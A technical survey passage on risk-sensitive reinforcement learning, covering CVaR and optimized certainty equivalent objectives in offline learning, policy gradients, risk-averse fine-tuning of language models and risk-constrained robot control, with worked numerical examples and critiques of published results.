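The linear bound has an extra factor of $d$. If each state-action pair has its own feature, then $d=SA$, so with 10 states and 5 actions the bound is 50 times the tabular one. The linear bound for the recursive objective also relies on the faulty averaging step.

*Pessimism Meets Risk* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) earlier studied entropic risk in the same linear setting. Its second algorithm uses variance information to improve the dependence on both d and the risk parameter.

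### Risk aversion in place of a penalty

The algorithms so far treat two kinds of uncertainty separately. The OCE accounts for chance in the environment (aleatoric uncertainty), which remains however much data the agent has. The penalty accounts for epistemic uncertainty, which comes from scarce data and shrinks as records accumulate. *One Risk to Rule Them All* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) proposes using risk aversion for both.

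1R2R trains an ensemble of neural networks on the fixed dataset, each of which predicts a normal distribution for the next state. Their predictions tend to agree where data are plentiful and diverge elsewhere. To simulate a step, 1R2R draws several candidate next states from the ensemble and picks one, mainly from those with the lowest current value estimates. This sampling approximates a recursive risk measure such as CVaR, without a separate penalty for scarce data. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then trains on a mixture of simulated and real transitions.

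Rigter and colleagues show how the two kinds of uncertainty combine in a simple case. Suppose each network predicts a standard deviation of $\sigma_A$, the networks' means vary with standard deviation $\sigma_E$, and the value changes by $k$ per unit of the next state. Then the value of the next state has variance $k^2(\sigma_A^2+\sigma_E^2)$, and its CVaR at 0.1 is $1.755\,|k|\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_E^2}$ below its mean. With $k=1$, $\sigma_A=3$ and $\sigma_E=4$, the reduction is 8.8. With unlimited data, $\sigma_E$ disappears and the reduction falls to 5.3, the part due to chance.

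They tested the method on simulated robots, currency trading and HIV treatment. The table gives results for the last two, where the objective was static CVaR at 0.1. CODAC is an earlier risk-sensitive offline method, and RAMBO is a risk-neutral one.

| Method | Currency, CVaR | Currency, mean | HIV, CVaR | HIV, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1R2R with CVaR | 64.0 | 78.8 | 53.9 | 73.5 |
| 1R2R without risk aversion | 31.4 | 99.7 | 41.2 | 56.7 |
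| 1R2R with a single network | 61.3 | 80.1 | 47.3 | 64.3 |
| CODAC | 67.6 | 74.0 | 26.7 | 59.9 |
| RAMBO | 28.7 | 99.6 | 52.5 | 73.3 |

In currency trading, risk aversion doubles the CVaR but lowers the mean. The ensemble adds little, so almost all of the gain comes from avoiding randomness in the environment. The robot benchmarks without noise are deterministic, so they isolate the effect of avoiding uncertainty about the model. On these benchmarks, 1R2R was competitive with the best risk-neutral methods, and without risk aversion its training diverged on several datasets.

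When random forces pushed the robots, 1R2R did worse on logs of mixed quality. On one walking task it reached a CVaR of 34.8, compared with 72.3 for CQL, a risk-neutral method that lowers the values of actions outside the data. Rigter and colleagues also chose the rollout length and the level of risk aversion by testing policies in the real environment, which an agent with only a log could not do.

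*RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024) applied a similar idea to a small rally car that learned by driving. A risk-averse objective combined with an estimate of epistemic uncertainty kept the car away from unfamiliar states and greatly reduced safety violations during training.

### When one penalty can serve both purposes

A single risk measure can handle both kinds of uncertainty if the model predicts a wide spread of outcomes where data is lacking. Suppose an agent knows that the risky action gives a reward of either 10 or $-90$, and starts with a uniform prior over the probability of a loss. After 20 records without a loss, it predicts a loss with probability $1/22$. The CVaR of that prediction at 0.05 is $-81$, so the agent rejects the action without any further penalty. After 980 records with 10 losses, the same calculation gives $-12$, close to the true value of $-10$.

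An ensemble may behave differently. If all 20 records show a reward of 10, every network can fit them by predicting 10, and the risk measure then has no disagreement to penalise. A penalty based on the number of records would still be 547, because it does not depend on their contents. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the related criticism that taking the lowest value in an ensemble can misrepresent uncertainty where data are scarce.

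Yoo and Woo (2025), in *Model Risk-sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning*, also object that small errors in an estimated return distribution can greatly distort its risk, and that 1R2R's guarantee holds only for normally distributed transitions. Their method uses a set of plausible return distributions around the estimate, enlarges the set when its value networks' estimates diverge, and optimises the worst risk in the set. In finance and driving simulations, it reduced risk by 11.2 to 18.5 per cent relative to the best earlier risk-sensitive offline method.

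An agent that maximises the mean should take a well-documented gamble with a higher average and avoid an undocumented one. A risk measure strong enough to exclude the undocumented gamble may also exclude the well-documented one. A risk-seeking agent's preference for spread would draw it towards actions it knows nothing about, so ERM-VI-LCB subtracts its penalty whether $\beta$ is positive or negative.

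Scarce data also cause errors that persist from step to step, whereas random variation partly averages out. Suppose an action pays either 1 at every step or $-1$ at every step, and the log does not show which. Over 100 steps the total is 100 or $-100$. A simulator that picks between the two rewards again at each step gives totals with a standard deviation of only 10, so a static risk measure applied to them would miss most of the risk. A recursive measure that assumes the worse outcome at every step still gives $-100$. Rigter and colleagues prefer recursive risk for a related reason, which is that it discourages the agent from leaving the region covered by the data at any step. For cases where uncertainty from scarce data and uncertainty from chance need different treatment, they suggest composite risk measures, which set the aversion to each independently.

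## Training a policy by gradient on a risk objective or constraint

When the policy is a neural network, programmers usually train it by policy gradient, which runs the current policy, estimates how the objective changes with the network's parameters $\theta$, and moves $\theta$ a small step in the direction that increases the objective. Early risk-sensitive versions each handled one measure, such as the variance or CVaR. *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures* (Tamar, Chow and colleagues, 2015) extended the method to all coherent risk measures, both static and recursive. That class includes CVaR but not entropic risk or mean-variance. For static OCEs, which include all three, there is a single short gradient formula.

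### The gradient of an OCE

Let R be the total reward of a trajectory, and let $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ be the probability that the policy picks action a in state s. For a fixed b, $\mathbb{E}[u(R-b)]$ is an ordinary expected value, and the standard policy-gradient identity applies. The best b also changes with $\theta$, but the objective is flat in b at its maximum, so a small change in b has no first-order effect. This is the envelope theorem, and it leaves

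$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{OCE}_u(R)=\mathbb{E}\Big[u(R-b^*)\sum_h\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(a_h\mid s_h)\Big],$$

provided the objective is smooth enough. An ordinary policy-gradient program can therefore maximise an OCE if it scores each trajectory by $u(R-b^*)$ instead of R. For CVaR the score is $(R-b^*)/\tau$ when R is below the quantile $b^*$, and zero otherwise.

The sum of log-probability gradients has mean zero, so adding a constant to every score does not change the expected gradient. For entropic risk, dropping the constant terms leaves a score of $-e^{-\beta(R-b^*)}/\beta$. In the two-action example at $\beta=0.1$, a loss of 90 has about 22,000 times the weight of a gain of 10.

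The formula holds for any class of policies, but following the gradient can only improve a policy within its class. Under a static OCE, the best policy may need the remaining budget as an input, so Wang and colleagues ran their policy optimisation on the augmented MDP.

Even the exact gradient can lead to a bad policy. Suppose the agent picks the risky action with probability $p$ and the safe one otherwise. The CVaR at 0.05 is $8-19.6p$ for $p$ up to about 0.96, and $-30+20p$ above that. Gradient ascent from $p=0.98$ raises $p$ to 1 and ends at a score of $-10$, although always choosing the safe action scores 8. At $p=0.98$ the best $b$ is 10, so the safe payment of 8 counts as a shortfall of 2 and incurs a penalty of 40, while the risky action incurs an average penalty of only 20. Because an OCE is convex in mixtures of distributions, whenever a policy mixes two actions in a single decision,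 the score can be lower for a mixture than for either action alone.

### Estimating b from the same batch

The program does not know $b^*$. For CVaR it usually runs N trajectories, takes the empirical $\tau$-quantile $\hat b$ of their total rewards, and computes

$$\frac{1}{\tau N}\sum_{i:\,R_i\le\hat b}(R_i-\hat b)\sum_h\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(a_{i,h}\mid s_{i,h}).$$

With $\tau=0.05$ and 1,000 trajectories, 950 contribute nothing to the gradient estimate. Of the remaining 50, the one at the quantile has $R_i=\hat b$ and also contributes nothing, so at most 49 affect the estimate. With 20 trajectories, the tail contains only the trajectory at the quantile, so the estimate is zero for any policy.

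Ties reduce the signal further. If the agent picks each of the two actions half the time, 1,000 plays contain about 5 losses of 90. The other 45 or so plays in the tail all pay 8, which equals $\hat b$, so only the 5 losses affect the update.

Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this waste as reducing sample efficiency by a factor of $1/\tau$. They prove that sampling directly from the worst fraction $\tau$ of trajectories, with the quantile known, would reduce the variance of the gradient estimate to at most $\tau$ times its usual value. The usual estimate is also biased, because $\hat b$ depends on the trajectories it is applied to. Under smoothness conditions that include continuous returns, the bias is at most of order $1/\sqrt N$.

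### Error bounds and a convergence rate

Gupte and colleagues analyse a related gradient, for rewards $X(\theta,\xi)$ that are differentiable in $\theta$ and depend on noise $\xi$ whose distribution $\theta$ does not affect. An investor's portfolio is an example, since the weights $\theta$ do not move the market. In terms of rewards, they show that

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{OCE}_u(X)=\mathbb{E}\big[u'(X-b^*)\,\nabla_\theta X\big].$$

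The weights $u'(X-b^*)$ average 1 and are largest for the worst outcomes. In most reinforcement learning problems, the policy changes the distribution of trajectories and the program cannot differentiate through the environment, so these results do not cover the estimator above.

Their estimator draws m samples, finds the $\hat b$ at which the average of $u'(X_i-b)$ crosses 1, and uses the same samples to average $u'(X_i-\hat b)\nabla_\theta X_i$. Reusing the samples does little harm here. Moving b from $b^*$ to $\hat b$ shifts all the weights in the same direction, and at $\hat b$ they average exactly 1. The average shift is therefore the gap between 1 and the average weight at $b^*$, which is an ordinary sampling error. If $\nabla_\theta X$ never exceeds M in length, $u'(X-b^*)$ has standard deviation at most $\sigma_1$, and $u'(X-b^*)\nabla_\theta X$ has standard deviation at most T, this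 gives a mean-squared error of at most

$$\frac{2(M^2\sigma_1^2+T^2)}{m}.$$

(The published bound has $M$ in place of $M^2$, which looks like a mistake.) The rate is better than the $1/\sqrt m$ rate that Gupte and colleagues prove for the OCE value itself. The theorem requires a twice differentiable utility, so it doesn't cover plain CVaR. They propose two smooth substitutes for CVaR.

Because the gradient estimate is biased, a fixed batch size would leave an error that more steps could not remove. The paper's algorithm, OCE-SG, therefore uses k samples at step k, so n steps take about $n^2/2$ samples. The last column of the table gives the paper's rates in terms of the total number of samples, s.

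| Objective | Quantity bounded | After n steps | In samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly concave | squared distance from the best $\theta$ | $1/n$ | $s^{-1/2}$ |
| Concave | shortfall of the averaged parameters | $1/\sqrt n$ | $s^{-1/4}$ |
| Neither | smallest squared gradient so far | $1/\sqrt n$ | $s^{-1/4}$ |

Neural networks belong in the last row, where the algorithm is guaranteed only to get close to a point with zero gradient. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many samples.

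One lemma behind these rates is wrong as stated, because it gives the OCE the same smoothness constant as X and ignores the curvature of u. If the reward is $\theta$ or $-\theta$ with equal probability, then X is linear in $\theta$ and its smoothness constant is 0, but its entropic value has a second derivative of magnitude $\beta$ at $\theta=0$. A larger constant should repair the proof when the curvature of u is bounded over the possible outcomes.

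The experiments cover classification, portfolios and prediction intervals, and none of them involves sequential decisions. On a heart disease dataset, a network trained on CVaR classified 87.8 per cent of cases correctly, compared with 85.6 per cent for one trained on the usual loss. These figures are consistent with a test set of 90 patients, in which case the difference would be two patients. The CVaR network's probabilities were much less reliable, with a calibration error of 0.37 against 0.10. On stock data, OCE-SG found a portfolio with the same CVaR as the one found by a dedicated solver. The clearest gain was in a small regression problem, where training on entropic risk reduced the calibration error from 0.072 to 0.029.

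### Blindness to success

The CVaR gradient has some problems that more samples do not fix. Greenberg and colleagues built a small maze in which the agent earns 16 points for reaching the target and loses 1 point per step, up to a total of 32. The short route passes through a zone where, in 20 per cent of episodes, a guard demands an exponentially distributed payment with a mean of 32 points. The average loss from crossing the zone is 6.4 points, but the average over the worst 5 per cent of cases is about 76, so the long route is better for CVaR at 0.05.

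With the standard CVaR gradient, the agent never learned the long route. It first learned to avoid the guard, and at one stage up to half of the episodes in a batch reached the target the long way. None of those episodes was ever among the worst 5 per cent, so none affected an update. In most updates, the agent had wandered without reaching the guard or the target in all the worst episodes, so these episodes all had the same return of $-32$. Every term $R_i-\hat b$ was then zero, and so was the gradient.

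Greenberg and colleagues call this blindness to success. Suppose a fraction $w>\tau$ of trajectories share the lowest return. They prove that the chance of escaping within n updates is at most

$$n\,e^{-2N(w-\tau)^2}.$$

With $w=0.25$, $\tau=0.05$ and 400 trajectories per batch, the chance is below one in ten million even after a million updates. Larger batches lower the bound further because a good trajectory is less likely to fall in the tail by chance. Earlier convergence proofs did not reveal the problem because they assumed continuous returns, which rules out such ties.

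Their remedy, CeSoR, has two parts. The first is a schedule that starts training at $\tau=1$, where the objective is the ordinary mean, and lowers the level linearly until it reaches the target after 80 per cent of the updates, so that the program can learn from successful trajectories early on. The second is a sampler that shifts the training conditions towards those that produce bad returns, for example by making the guard appear more often and impose a larger penalty. Importance weights correct for this shift. A fifth of each batch still comes from the original conditions, and the program uses it to estimate the quantile.

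In the maze, the agent trained with the schedule alone took the short route because training on the mean made it less cautious. With the sampler alone, the agent did not learn from its successful episodes. With both, it learned the long route.

CeSoR also reduced the CVaR cost by 28 per cent relative to the baselines in a driving game where the agent follows an erratic car, with $\tau=0.01$. The standard CVaR method did worse there than a program that maximised the mean, even when judged by CVaR, which is less surprising given that only four of the 400 episodes in each batch fall in the tail. In a third task, allocating servers to user requests, the standard method kept 8 servers running at all times, whereas CeSoR used 5 by default and added more when demand peaked.

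The sampler needs control over the training conditions, which is easy to get in a simulator but often impossible elsewhere. The schedule is a heuristic. Greenberg and colleagues prove that CeSoR keeps the convergence guarantee of the standard method, but their proof again assumes continuous returns, so it does not cover the maze.

### Fine-tuning language models on CVaR

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) adapts this schedule to language models. Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) maximises the average score that a reward model gives to the language model's responses, minus a penalty for drifting from the original model. Chaudhary and colleagues first train on whole batches, then gradually restrict each update to the responses with the worst scores. They start from a model already trained on good examples, so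 that there are successes to learn from.

They tested GPT-2 and the larger GPT-J on completing film reviews positively and continuing toxic text harmlessly. The risk-averse GPT-2 models scored higher than ordinary RLHF on both tasks, most clearly on the worst prompts. The scores do not measure whether a completion makes sense. In one example, the prompt calls a film awful and its plot stupid, and the risk-averse model continues by calling the acting fantastic. This completion scores 0.69, compared with $-1.50$ for the RLHF completion.

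Ranking a whole batch by score puts the hardest prompts in the tail, however well the model responds to them. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, instead take the CVaR of the responses to each prompt separately and average over prompts. They use the OCE form directly, training a second, small network alongside the policy to predict the best b for each prompt and risk level, so the threshold no longer comes from ranking the current batch. The risk level is an input to the language model, so a user can change it after training. They prove convergence to a stationary point, with an error of order $1/\sqrt T$ after T updates.

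The main experiments use Pythia-70M, a very small model. The table shows CVaR on a safety task, where a higher score means less harmful responses. Liu and colleagues trained the adjustable model at levels 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and tested it at levels in between.

| Model | $\tau=0.2$ | $\tau=0.4$ | $\tau=0.6$ | $\tau=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | −2.83 | −2.66 | −2.60 | −2.38 |
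| Tail selection, trained at 0.9 | 5.57 | 6.62 | 7.55 | 8.74 |
| Tail selection, trained at 0.1 | 8.48 | 8.68 | 9.06 | 9.14 |
| Tail selection, one model per level | 8.58 | 8.73 | 9.10 | 9.21 |
| Adjustable model | 8.54 | 8.71 | 9.08 | 9.19 |

The adjustable model matches four separately trained ones. The single model trained at 0.1 nearly matches them too, and all these differences are smaller than the standard deviation of about 0.2 across training runs. Caution doesn't seem to hurt performance on this task, since the model trained at 0.1 beats the one trained at 0.9 even at level 0.8, which is close to the mean. Film reviews show more sign of a trade-off. At level 0.8 the adjustable model scores 0.90 and the model trained at 0.1 scores 0.79, although the runs vary by 0.2 or more.

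In a separate comparison with one model per level, the OCE gradient beat tail selection in most cases. Liu and colleagues report similar results for the adjustable method on models with up to 8 billion parameters.

### Risk as a constraint

Often the goal is to do a task well while keeping some risk within a limit. Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, give the agent a main reward $r_0$ and a safety reward $r_1$, such as minus its speed. In the version they test, the agent maximises the expected discounted sum of $r_0$ subject to

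$$\mathrm{OCE}_u\big(r_1(s_T,a_T)\big)\ge c,$$

where T is a random time that equals t with probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$.

This OCE applies to the reward of a single randomly chosen step, so it is neither static nor recursive. This makes the problem much easier because, for a fixed $b$, the constraint is an ordinary discounted sum of the modified reward $b+u(r_1-b)$, so the agent does not need to remember a budget. The drawback is that the constraint does not measure how violations cluster. A policy that breaks the speed limit at every step in 1 per cent of runs has the same score as one that breaks it equally badly at a random 1 per cent of steps in every run.

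To handle the constraint, Lee and colleagues introduce a multiplier $\lambda\ge0$, a price for violating it. For fixed b and $\lambda$, any standard algorithm can train the policy on the reward

$$r_0+\lambda\,\big(b+u(r_1-b)-c\big).$$

Finding the right Lagrange multiplier solves the original problem only if there is no duality gap. For a fixed b, an earlier theorem on ordinary constrained reinforcement learning guarantees that there is no gap under Slater's condition, which requires some policy to satisfy the constraint strictly. Lee and colleagues extend the result to the OCE problem by assuming that Slater's condition holds for every b in some region around the optimal b. With a neural network, the remaining gap is proportional to the network's approximation error divided by $1-\gamma$.

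This region is unknown, and for b outside it the constraint may be impossible to meet. With CVaR, for example, $b+\mathbb{E}[u(r_1-b)]$ never exceeds b, so no policy can satisfy the constraint if b is below c. Lee and colleagues suggest starting from a sensible value of b and searching from there.

Their algorithm repeats three steps:

1. It trains the policy on the modified reward with b and $\lambda$ fixed. They use PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method.
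2. It runs the new policy to collect fresh trajectories.
3. It moves b uphill, and raises $\lambda$ if the constraint fails or lowers it if there is slack.

The convergence theorem assumes that step 1 always returns a nearly optimal policy and that the optimal value changes smoothly with b and $\lambda$. When the gradients are noisy, the algorithm then gets within $\varepsilon$ of a stationary point after on the order of $\varepsilon^{-8}$ iterations, so halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the number of iterations by 256.

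### Experiments with constraints

Lee and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots from the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark, with small random disturbances to every action and CVaR at level 0.3. In the navigation tasks, each violation counts as 1 and the limit is 0. The table gives averages over the last ten evaluation episodes. The baseline is unconstrained PPO.

| Task | Cost, PPO | Cost, constrained | Reward, PPO | Reward, constrained |
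|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 150.8 | 0 | 24.3 | 2.6 |
| Circle | 206.7 | 0 | 60.2 | 39.2 |
| Goal | 45.1 | 0 | 21.9 | 13.6 |
| Push | 38.5 | 0 | 0.9 | 2.4 |

The constrained agent had no violations, though in the Button task it lost almost 90 per cent of its reward. Ten episodes without a violation are weak evidence of safety, because an agent that had violations independently in a quarter of episodes would have a more than 5 per cent chance of completing ten episodes without one.

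These tasks also provide little evidence about risk measures. When the cost is 0 or 1 and the limit is 0, CVaR meets the limit only if violations have probability zero, and the same is true of the average cost. Slater's condition fails because no policy can get strictly below a limit of zero, so the duality theorem does not apply.

The speed-limit tasks are a better test because speed varies continuously. Lee and colleagues trained four simulated robots for up to 18 million steps, and had to tune the step sizes for b and $\lambda$ extensively. By the end of training, the learned b matched the 0.3 upper quantile of the speed distribution (up to sign), as the theory predicts, and rewards had become more stable.

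### What the constraint guarantees when the risk is estimated

Convergence to a stationary point does not bound how far the final policy violates the constraint, and the theorem does not limit violations during training. The OCE formula can still be used to check a finished policy. Lee and colleagues show that, because an OCE is a maximum over b, the program may optimise b together with the policy. If a policy meets the constraint at the learned b, it also meets the true constraint, even if that b is wrong, because a poor b can only make the policy look less safe than it is.

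This holds for exact expectations. If the program picks b to maximise the score on a set of trajectories and then checks the constraint on the same trajectories, the upward bias of the plug-in estimator returns, and an unsafe policy can pass. Fixing the policy and b before running fresh trajectories for the check avoids this bias. The quantity to check is then an ordinary average, so a standard lower confidence limit is enough.

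The number of trajectories that Hoeffding's inequality requires grows like $1/\tau^2$, as it does when estimating a single CVaR. If $r_1$ spans one unit, putting the 95 per cent lower limit within 0.1 of the average takes about 1,700 independent trajectories at $\tau=0.3$. Lee and colleagues used 8 trajectories at a time to update b and $\lambda$.
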